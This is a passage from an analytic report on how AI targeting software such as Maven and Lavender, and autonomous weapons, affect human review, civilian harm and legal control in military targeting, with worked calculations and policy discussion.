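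The legal row reflects missing information more than proof that lawyers are absent. Russia and China have both joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires legal advisers to be available to commanders when necessary. Russia also has a 2002 law-of-war manual, available in English as Romanovski's translation, *Manual on International Humanitarian Law for the Armed Forces* (2017). But neither the treaty nor the manual establishes that a lawyer reviews a target before a battery fires.

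The American and NATO column describes rules. Comparing those rules with Russian conduct in Ukraine would make the Western system look better than the evidence allows, because American forces have broken or bypassed some of them, as at Kunduz.

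## What has AI software changed in the making and approval of target lists?

AI software now does much of the searching, sorting and drafting that staffs once did by hand before a target reached the commander. US doctrine still leaves approval to the commander, but software increasingly supplies the options. If the staff uses the software to produce more targets, people have less time to consider each one.

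The AI programs used here are *decision support systems*, which gather data and propose or rank targets for people to decide on. Unlike autonomous weapons, they don't carry out the attack.

### Maven in 2026

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts who spent 16-hour days watching drone video, its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, told Congress in May (Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*). Engineers trained *computer vision* programs, which recognize objects in images, to alert analysts when something of interest appeared. Google was the first main technology partner but left in 2018 after protests, according to Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*. Palantir, an American data company, replaced Google. Its Maven Smart System combines drone video, satellite images, radar and text on one screen.

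The Maven Smart System has spread quickly. A 2024 contract provided for thousands of users at five commands (Albon 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). Stanley counted more than 50,000 users in May 2026, and by September there were more than 100,000 (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps widened its access on 1 October (Vincent 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). The Pentagon is also making Maven a *program of record*, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. The user totals do not show how many of those users review targets.

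An official quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) said that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems. Analysts therefore spend less time moving information between screens. But if an analyst, a lawyer and a commander all use one system, they may all read the same mistaken record, much as the reviewers did before the Belgrade strike.

### What the software does at each stage

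| Work | What the software does | What people still do | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting objects | Searches images and flags possible targets | Judge what the object is and whether it is a military objective | Faster, but people may never look at what the software ignores |
| Proposing and ranking targets | Combines sources and suggests candidates | Validate, rank and approve | Faster, and mere confirmation if reviewers only accept or reject suggestions |
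| Matching weapons | Suggests munitions | Choose the weapon and the acceptable risk | Faster, and possibly reduced to confirmation |
| Legal and damage reviews | Answers legal questions and helps study the civilian surroundings | Judge whether the expected harm would be excessive | Faster preparation; the commander's duty is unchanged |
| Assessing results | Can compare images from before and after a strike | Judge lost function and civilian harm | Little public evidence of change |

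Software has come closest to removing a human decision in detection, because it helps determine which footage nobody watches. During a 2019 raid in Syria, while most American surveillance was trained on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. According to Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, the attack killed two farm labourers and maimed a third man, Barakat. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, people wrongly judged the vehicle a threat after the software had correctly detected it.

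Early versions also made many detection errors. In unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, the first models' accuracy was below 30 percent and sometimes below 10, according to journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, as relayed by Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). "Accuracy" here could mean the share of real targets the software found or the share of its alarms that were correct. At 30 percent, the software would miss 70 of 100 real launchers under the first meaning, and 70 of every 100 alarms would be false under the second. Reviewers would notice false alarms more easily than missed launchers. These figures describe old models and are weak evidence about today's.

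Software can combine call records, social media activity and camera footage to suggest that a person is a combatant. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* illustrates this with a fictional attack based on real technology. A machine-translated text message triggers an emergency procedure, but the analyst can't read the dialect and the translator is away. The program then gives the phone's registered owner a risk score of seven out of ten, based on his social media posts, contacts and movements, and the analyst has three minutes to review that evidence. The analyst still makes the formal decision, but has no independent way to check the message.

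In the 2026 war with Iran, US forces reportedly used Maven with Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to help select munitions as well as targets, according to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). A weapon recommendation can conceal an earlier human choice. If a program recommends two bombs for a fuel depot, somebody must have decided that a 0.8 chance of success was enough. A planner who accepts the recommendation may never consider whether the target warrants a third bomb.

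**Legal and damage reviews.** Stanley told Congress that AI agents on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, were giving staff real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict. He did not say that the agents reviewed individual strikes. The platform had 1.2 million users and had delivered training to more than 30,000 people. In one Army exercise, an AI assistant cut the time for civilian assessments by 97 percent. A lawyer could learn about the clinic beside the depot from such a tool, but somebody must still weigh the patients' lives against the military advantage. Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed* argues that AI should support these judgments, not replace them.

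**Assessment.** A program comparing images could spot the depot's collapsed roof but might miss portable pumps that keep the fuel moving. In testimony, Stanley claimed faster targeting in Iran but did not mention damage assessment.

### How many minutes does each target get?

Stanley said that Maven and a related data platform had enabled US forces to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets" in Iran within weeks. That month, the head of Central Command put the total number of munitions at 13,629, barely more than one per target, so the Pentagon may be counting individual aimpoints as targets.

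Stanley also said that the software had cut targeting times "from days into seconds". In the same statement, he said the time needed to synchronize targeting in the Middle East had fallen from weeks to hours. The two figures may describe different tasks, but he doesn't say when either measurement starts or ends. A program could produce a list in seconds while the reviews still took hours.

He gives no number of reviewers either, so the time that people spent on each target can't be calculated. The formula itself is simple:

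**minutes per target = reviewers × hours worked × 60 ÷ targets**

The table compares two US Army figures with a hypothetical case in which the 13,000 strikes were spread evenly over 40 days, or 325 a day, and 20 reviewers each worked ten hours a day on targets. The Army told government auditors that it had identified 55 targets a day with AI during a deployment and could reach 5,000 a day with more advanced tools, according to Slashdot's *US Army Says It Could Acquire Targets Faster With 'Advanced AI'*.

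| Targets per day | Staff time per target, 20 reviewers | Time per target for one approving commander |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 3 hours 38 minutes | 10 minutes 55 seconds |
| 325 | 37 minutes | 1 minute 51 seconds |
| 5,000 | 2 minutes 24 seconds | 7 seconds |

The 37 minutes of staff time per target is a total, so if an analyst, an operations officer and a lawyer all have to examine each target, each has about 12 minutes. Keeping that total at 5,000 targets a day would require about 308 reviewers instead of 20. Commanders can also delegate approvals or approve many targets at once, but then one person no longer considers every target individually.

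Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that the head of the US agency that ran much of Maven said a 20-person targeting team at Fort Bragg had outperformed the 2,000-strong cell behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He also said that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, both choosing and dismissing targets. Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a Georgetown University study of the unit, linked the staffing comparison to the unit's exercises and presented the 1,000 decisions as a goal. The comparison measured efficiency, not how many targets the team identified correctly. If one person made each decision, a team of 20 working at that rate would have an average of 72 seconds per decision.

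Human Rights Watch argues that a military can't choose a fast method of attack and then use the lack of time to excuse skipping precautions. This argument is strongest for planned targets. The missile launcher that will leave in 25 minutes creates real time pressure, but the depot will still be there tomorrow, so a staff with only two minutes for it has usually set that limit itself.

### Gospel and Lavender

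The most detailed claims about rushed review concern Israel's war in Gaza. Of the AI systems used there, Gospel proposed targets, mainly buildings, and Lavender identified people as suspected members of armed groups. Airwars says Lavender at one stage identified 37,000 potential targets. It quotes an Israeli intelligence source who reported spending 20 seconds on each target and having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

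At about 20 seconds per name, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 21 ten-hour days. According to the Israeli magazine +972, which published the original account in April 2024, the main check was often whether the person was male. The magazine's sources also said that an early check of a sample had found the system right about 90 percent of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it would have been misidentified, and most of them would presumably have passed the check for being male.

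The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently under the law. The army has been more open about Gospel, saying in 2023 that the system recommended targets and that the goal was a complete match between its recommendation and a person's own identification.

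The army's denial and the sources' account may partly describe the same process. A database that cross-references intelligence can still produce a list of names, and a rule requiring independent examination doesn't show how long the examination took. The 20-second figure comes from one anonymous source and may not have been typical, but if it is accurate, the decision had effectively become a confirmation. Human Rights Watch separately found that four digital tools Israel used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

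### Do people trust the machine too much?

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when there are good reasons to doubt it. Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested this in *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024). Volunteers in a simulated drone task decided whether people in briefly shown images were enemy combatants or civilians. A robot then gave a randomly chosen answer. When it differed from theirs, the volunteers usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy dropped substantially.

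The images were meant to leave people unsure, and the volunteers were not trained analysts. Real targeting software should also do better than chance, and following good advice is often sensible. If a program judges 95 percent of targets correctly and a reviewer working alone judges 80 percent correctly, the reviewer would make fewer mistakes by always agreeing with the program, but would catch none of its errors. A reviewer who caught four in five of those errors, without rejecting valid targets, would cut the error rate from 5 percent to 1 percent. To do that, the reviewer would need information that the program lacked or had misread.

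In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If targeting staff behave similarly, a short introductory course could make some of them trust the software more than they should. Both experiments predate the war with Iran, and neither tested an experienced team reviewing a real target folder.

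Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 said that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The hearing notice, Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists witnesses from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two other institutions. Oliverio's article concludes that the approver needs enough time, information and authority to make a meaningful choice, according to a Russian summary of it, Lenta.ru's *Конгрессу США рассказали об опасном аспекте развития ИИ* (2026).

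Asking whether the person approving a strike had enough time, authority and correct information is more useful than asking whether a human was "in the loop". A commander with seven seconds per target doesn't have enough time. The people who approved the Belgrade strike had authority but lacked correct information.

### Could software improve the decision?

Supporters argue that software can find things that tired people miss. Task & Purpose reports that retired General Joseph Votel, a former head of Central Command, favours using AI in target selection because it can search huge amounts of data much faster than people can. David Deptula, the retired general who criticized strict casualty limits, distinguishes between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* adds that analysts still verify intelligence,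 lawyers still review it and commanders still make the final decision, though this doesn't show how much attention they can give these tasks.

The Kunduz strike is perhaps the best argument for more software. A simple program without advanced AI could have taken less than a second to match the coordinates the crew sent to headquarters with the hospital's entry on the no-strike list. The same check would have failed in Belgrade because the databases had the embassy's old address. Warnings also help only if people act on them, and officials reportedly bypassed such warnings before the Minab strike.

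Software can also free time for judgment, if the staff uses it that way. Suppose an analyst needs an hour to prepare a target folder and a program cuts this to 15 minutes. In a ten-hour day, the analyst could prepare 40 folders instead of ten, or prepare the same ten and spend 45 extra minutes checking each one. The commander's demand for targets largely determines which happens. Stanley's evidence of success consists mainly of more targets, more users and shorter times, which suggests that the Pentagon values faster production at least as much as extra checking.

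Producing more targets can also cancel out an improvement in accuracy. If 1 percent of 325 daily targets are wrong, the staff has about three wrong targets a day. A system that halved the error rate but produced 5,000 targets a day would leave it with 25 wrong targets a day.

### Did civilian harm rise in Somalia because of Maven?

In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept published a comparison of American strikes in Somalia before and after Maven's computer vision arrived there, which happened in December 2017 according to Manson's book. The comparison uses Airwars' records for the two years before and the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the main results, from which the deaths per strike can be calculated.

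| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The minimum death toll more than tripled, rising by 54. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so about 35 of the additional deaths correspond to the greater number of strikes and about 19 to more deaths per strike.

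Maven may still have contributed to the first 35, because finding more targets was one of its purposes. But other changes could explain both parts of the increase. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. It also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, while the military relied more on private contractors. A looser standard of certainty would probably produce more strikes and more harm per strike even without new software.

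Poor intelligence may have made the looser rules more dangerous. A senior Somali security official said there was not enough intelligence to justify the strikes, according to The Nation's *Death From Above*. The counts are also uncertain, because several forces have carried out attacks in Somalia and it can be hard to tell which force was responsible for a strike, according to New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes*. The numbers are small enough that a few strikes could change the comparison. One in seven of the 64 strikes in the first period is only about nine, and three more harmful strikes would have raised that period's rate to 19 percent, close to the later rate.

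The Intercept says it is "nigh impossible" to examine enough cases to establish AI's role, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. But it concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That conclusion is much better supported than a claim that Maven caused the additional deaths. Palantir replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians, but its published reply contains no figures.

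On the night of 2 February 2024, American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Central Command's chief technology officer later said computer vision had helped identify them. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old Iraqi student, and the Pentagon later accepted responsibility for a civilian death. A fair test of Maven's effect would compare similar strikes with and without it under the same rules, but the military may not have the records to do that.

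When Airwars asked about AI, a military spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used it in the targeting process, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those the officer had described. Yet the US agency that analyses satellite imagery already puts a standard notice on intelligence it generates with AI. Keeping that notice in the target folder and the strike record would let investigators trace at least some of the software's mistakes.

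## Which decisions does an autonomous weapon take over, and can planning make up for them?

Unlike software for target lists, which leaves the attack to people, an autonomous weapon can choose and attack targets on its own. The number of human decisions this removes depends heavily on the mission. For example, a crew could send a loitering munition similar to the Russian Lancet against the pump house of the fuel depot, which the commander has already approved for attack. The crew could instead send the same weapon to search a valley for missile launchers and attack any it finds.

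In the first mission, people still make nearly all the judgments they would make for an ordinary guided bomb. In the second, software identifies the target, and people must program any check for nearby civilians into it before launch.

### One weapon, two missions

| Step | Sent against the pump house | Searching for launchers |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Analysts found the depot weeks ago | Software scans the valley |
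| Fix | Analysts established what the building is and where; the weapon's camera only improves the aim | Software compares each vehicle with a stored description |
| Track | Little to do, since the building can't move | Software keeps the vehicle in view |
| Target | The commander approved this attack, with legal advice and an estimate of civilian harm | The commander approved a search; a match triggers an attack |
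| Engage | People can call it off before launch, or later by radio | The same, but without a radio link nobody knows which vehicle is about to be hit |
| Assess | Staff check the pump house | Staff must first find out what the weapon hit |

On the depot mission, an autonomous weapon mainly takes away the crew's last look at the target, when they might have noticed a bus beside the pumps. Forces already accept that loss when they fire cruise missiles or drop satellite-guided bombs through cloud. The weapon's camera also wouldn't catch an error like the apparent one at Minab. If analysts had recorded a school as a naval building, the camera's image would match the stored picture because both would show the same school.

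The launcher mission changes much more. In the earlier example, an analyst recognized the launcher at 10:06 from the missile on its back and the crew lowering its stabilizing legs. With an autonomous weapon, somebody has to describe beforehand what counts as a launcher. Even an excellent description can't cover the farmhouse, because nobody knew that a launcher would park there.

Planners could add a rule against attacking within 150 metres of any building. This would protect the family in the farmhouse if the software recognized the house. But it would also prevent an attack on a launcher beside an empty barn, and it would not protect people in a tent or on a passing bus. A pilot with a clear view could often tell these cases apart.

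### How good does the description have to be?

The same written description can provide the reasonable certainty that positive identification requires in one place but not in another. In an invented example, the software recognizes 95 percent of launchers and mistakes 1 percent of other long vehicles for launchers. Each area contains two launchers, and there are enough weapons to attack every vehicle the software identifies as a launcher.

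| Area and description | Other long vehicles | Launchers matched | Wrong matches | Share of attacks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert, standard description | 10 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 5% |
| Valley, standard description | 300 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 61% |
| Valley, stricter description | 300 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 23% |

The software is equally good in the first two rows, but the valley has far more traffic, so a successful test in the desert would be little guide to how the weapon would perform in the valley. In the third row, planners have demanded a closer match, which cuts the false matches to one in 1,000 but makes the software miss half the launchers. People can make this choice about risk before launch, provided they know roughly how many tankers and lorries use the road.

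Some targets are easier to describe than others. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the early 1990s, searches for radar signals and compares them with a library of known hostile ones. Few civilian objects transmit like an air defence radar, so matching signals should produce fewer mistakes than matching the outline of a long vehicle. However, the signal does not indicate whether civilians live next to the radar.

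### What does it mean for a weapon to "select" a target?

The usual definition of an autonomous weapon depends on the word "select". Sari (2026) argues in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that this word obscures most of the steps involved in choosing a target. In NATO doctrine, selection is a long process of narrowing, from political approval of target sets to positive identification just before the attack. A weapon that searches for launchers performs only the last part of this process, because people have already chosen launchers as the type of target.

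Sari distinguishes that kind of search from two extremes. At one extreme, a weapon would do everything from discovering candidate targets to validating them. He considers this unrealistic for now, because a weapon in the field lacks the computing power and intelligence of a headquarters, and no headquarters has automated the whole process either. The most cited case is the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, reportedly used in Libya in 2020. A United Nations panel credited it with a "fire, forget and find" capability, but Sari notes that the panel's account doesn't establish that the drone developed and validated its own targets. The drone's maker disputes that it acted autonomously, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

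At the other extreme, people choose a specific target beforehand and the weapon only guides itself to it. In Sari's view, the machine then selects nothing, however sophisticated its guidance. The pump house mission is an example.

The distinction has legal consequences. Sari divides the duty to verify a target into four elements: gathering information, assessing its reliability, characterizing the target legally, and singling out the actual person or object. People can do all four for the pump house before launching the weapon. For the launchers, they can study photographs, check their sources and get a lawyer's advice that enemy launchers are military objectives, but they can't single out a vehicle that nobody has found yet.

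Sari concludes that the duty to verify continues until someone or something identifies the actual target, so people can't fully discharge it when they activate the weapon. By his account, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) suggests that people must complete verification before launch, and holds that they may never delegate legal assessments to a machine. If Sari is right about what verification involves and the ICRC is right about who must do it and when, it is hard to see how anyone could lawfully send a weapon to search for launchers without a person watching.

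### Directive 3000.09

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People who authorize or operate them must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. The weapons must also have performed well under realistic conditions.

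The directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and it doesn't define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment varies with the circumstances. Such a standard can fit both missions, but it gives an officer planning the launcher search little idea of how much judgment is too little.

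Under the directive's definitions, a *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, so the pump house mission is semi-autonomous. The launcher search is autonomous unless the launchers count as a specific group. The directive gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as one example of such a group.

Just Security describes a case that falls between the two. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank could have gone 10 kilometres in any direction, so the search area could cover about 314 square kilometres. The drones might attack single vehicles in villages that no one checked, when the commander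 had approved an attack on a formation in one place.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous can depend as much on how people use it as on what it can do. The American company Anduril says its Altius drone can carry out a whole mission under an operator's supervision. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack, which would make the drone semi-autonomous in practice. If a commander removed that requirement, the same drone would count as autonomous.

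New autonomous weapons may need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Officials must work through a full-page flowchart, with a working group to help them, according to Breaking Defense. The Defense Department can waive the review for urgent military need. A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense that the 2023 directive was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that little had changed but considered this a missed opportunity, because the directive kept the waivers and left key terms ambiguous.

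The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update to the 2023 text within 90 days, by 3 September, and yearly reviews after that. No revised text seems to be public, so the 2023 wording is the latest available. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI that respects the chain of command, but it doesn't specify whether "appropriate levels of human judgment" should stay.

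Congress may settle that point. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the phrase into law and require systems that let people exercise "ultimate human responsibility", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The draft could still change a great deal, and it may never become law.

In February 2026 the Pentagon also clashed with one of its suppliers, the AI company Anthropic, over issues that included the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. The June memorandum required agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable AI that American forces depend on.

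Demand for these weapons is growing. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports plans for a new command, led by a four-star officer, which would bring together the military's scattered drone programmes and is due to begin operating by October 2027.

### What other governments want

Governments discuss autonomous weapons in a group of experts under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The chair's draft of 5 June 2026 covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without the operator intervening. It excludes a system when the people planning or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets. The draft would therefore cover the launcher search but not the pump house mission. The United States had argued in 2025 for excluding weapons that home in on a target their operator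 intended to hit.

Governments agree much less about what people must do. In 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile supported a requirement for meaningful human control. That year Russia accepted the need for human control over machines, and Britain promised that its weapons would always be under human control. China said that such phrases were too general and needed defining. Some positions may have shifted since then, but the disagreement has lasted. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, still lists three different policy formulas among Australia's coalition partners. The UN secretary-general's goal of a binding treaty by 2026 looked out of reach by July.

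### Control through planning, or at the moment of attack?

Merel Ekelhof and Mark Roorda, who have both studied autonomous weapons as part of military targeting, argue that people exercise control throughout the process, so it is a mistake to look only at the last seconds. On this view, people set the objective, choose the target or type of target, estimate the harm, pick the weapon and limit where it may go. Using an autonomous weapon is one of those choices, and a commander can reject it if the area is too crowded.

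This describes the pump house mission well. It also shows a problem with requiring a person to watch the target at the moment of impact, since that requirement would forbid many ordinary missiles.

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, consider control at the planning stage alone too permissive. They point out that it offers little help with dynamic targeting, because planners can't examine a target that hasn't appeared yet. They are especially worried about a weapon operating unsupervised among civilians. But they reject a single strict rule for every weapon, since a ship's defences against incoming missiles raise fewer problems than a weapon searching a town. They would make the required control depend on the mission, the place and how the weapon works.

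| Level | Who does what | When Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Normally |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses | Normally |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve | For planned targets, or in orderly surroundings where a person confirms that no civilians are present |
| 4 | Software selects and attacks, but a person can stop it | For defending occupied sites and vehicles |
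| 5 | Software selects and attacks without further human involvement | Never |

The pump house mission passes because a person chose the building and ordered the attack. The launcher search is at level 5 and fails. A radio link through which an operator approved each vehicle would move it to level 3, but with a family in the farmhouse, approval would not be enough and a person would have to choose the target. Amoroso and Tamburrini also say loitering calls for more control because it makes a weapon's behaviour harder to predict.

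The main military objection to requiring an operator's approval for every attack is that the enemy may jam the link between operator and weapon. Ukrainian intelligence says that Russia's V2U drone, deployed in 2025, can select and attack targets where radio control is impossible. Under an approval requirement, an army would have to keep such a weapon on the ground in those places or send a crew.

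Level 5 is also the only place where Amoroso and Tamburrini keep the kind of uniform rule they criticize elsewhere. They would forbid an unsupervised search for warships in an empty stretch of ocean, where the risk to civilians might be lower than in many attacks they allow. They could reply that danger to civilians is only one of their concerns, and that they also want a moral agent to make decisions about people's lives, including the lives of a warship's crew.

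Others want a human decision on each attack. The British organization Article 36 has pressed since 2013 for meaningful human control over individual attacks. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, makes a narrower argument. In August 2009 he was leading an American Ranger platoon in a long firefight in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated the enemy was closing in, so he authorized his men to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He concludes that AI should inform such decisions but never make them in close ground combat, though autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean.

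In Ramos's story, a person with several sources of information made the wrong decision, as people did at Uruzgan, so it doesn't show that people make these decisions well. Ramos thinks AI might have flagged contradictions that day. His better argument is about context. A figure in a window could be hanging out washing or preparing to shoot, and a soldier may be able to infer which from behaviour that no stored description covers. In the valley, this is a much stronger reason for a person to decide about the vehicle beside the farmhouse than about one alone on a bare hillside.

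### Can anyone judge proportionality in advance?

Staff can estimate the harm at the pump house before launch, and the commander can weigh the 13 expected casualties against the effect on the two brigades. For the launcher search, staff can only estimate what the weapon might encounter.

Average expected harm can be badly misleading. Suppose the weapons will find ten launchers, nine in empty country and one beside a house sheltering 20 people. The expected harm is two casualties per launcher, which a commander might well accept. A person looking at the launcher by the house would see 20 people at risk for one vehicle, and might wait for it to move.

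Whether the law allows the average depends partly on what counts as "an attack". If releasing the weapons is one attack, the commander weighs 20 casualties against ten launchers. If each dive is a separate attack, the tenth dive needs its own judgment. Sari gives a reason to prefer the second reading: proportionality applies only to attacks on military objectives, so the target has to be verified first, and when a weapon searches for its target, verification isn't complete at activation.

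Planning can still make up for these decisions in some places. If the search area is a desert where no launcher could be within several kilometres of a civilian, the expected harm is close to zero wherever the weapon strikes, so planners don't have to rely on an average across possible attacks. Planning isn't enough in the populated valley, because planners can't know that the harm would be acceptable beside each house.

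### How still does the scene have to be?

Sari cites a 2021 Stockholm International Peace Research Institute study that left open how long an assessment made before activation remains valid. The question applies even to a fixed target, because the people around it move.

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each hour that something important changes at the depot, such as families taking shelter there. The chance of a change since the last check is about 38 percent if that check was 48 hours before the attack, and about 0.5 percent if it was half an hour before. On these figures, the commander would gain far more from a new drone image just before launch than from having someone watch the weapon's final seconds. This supports Ekelhof and Roorda, as long as the planning includes that late check.

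The same remedy works only partly in the valley. A drone could survey the road, and the crew could limit the search to the next ten minutes. But nobody has looked at the ground around the launcher, because nobody knows where the launcher is. If the survey found the launcher, the staff could send the weapon against that one vehicle and avoid most of the problem.

### Does approving a category mean deciding on each attack?

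A commander who approves an attack on the pump house has chosen that building, while one who approves a search for launchers has agreed to attack whatever the software identifies as a launcher, within certain limits. The second is still a human decision for which the commander is responsible, but people disagree about whether it involves enough human judgment.

Current doctrine suggests that it generally isn't. When a commander opens a kill box or approves a category of time-sensitive target, someone still identifies each object before attacking it. Ekelhof and Roorda's argument relies on the whole process, including positive identification after the commander's approval. Removing the person who does this weakens the process, so the safeguards in today's doctrine alone can't show that the launcher search is under control. Ekelhof and Roorda would have to show that area limits, time limits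 and testing replace what that person did, which they might do in the desert but probably not in the valley.

Landmines are a possible counterexample, because nobody decides on each explosion. But governments wrote special rules for mines, which suggests they did not think a general decision to lay them gave enough protection.

The two missions also differ in what a commander would have to answer for after a mistake. If the pump house turned out to be a school, investigators could ask why the commander had approved that building. If the weapon in the valley destroyed a village's fuel tanker, the commander could truthfully say that the order was to attack launchers. The person who wrote the description could say it was accurate, and the engineers could say that one wrong match in 100 was within the specification. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this an accountability gap.
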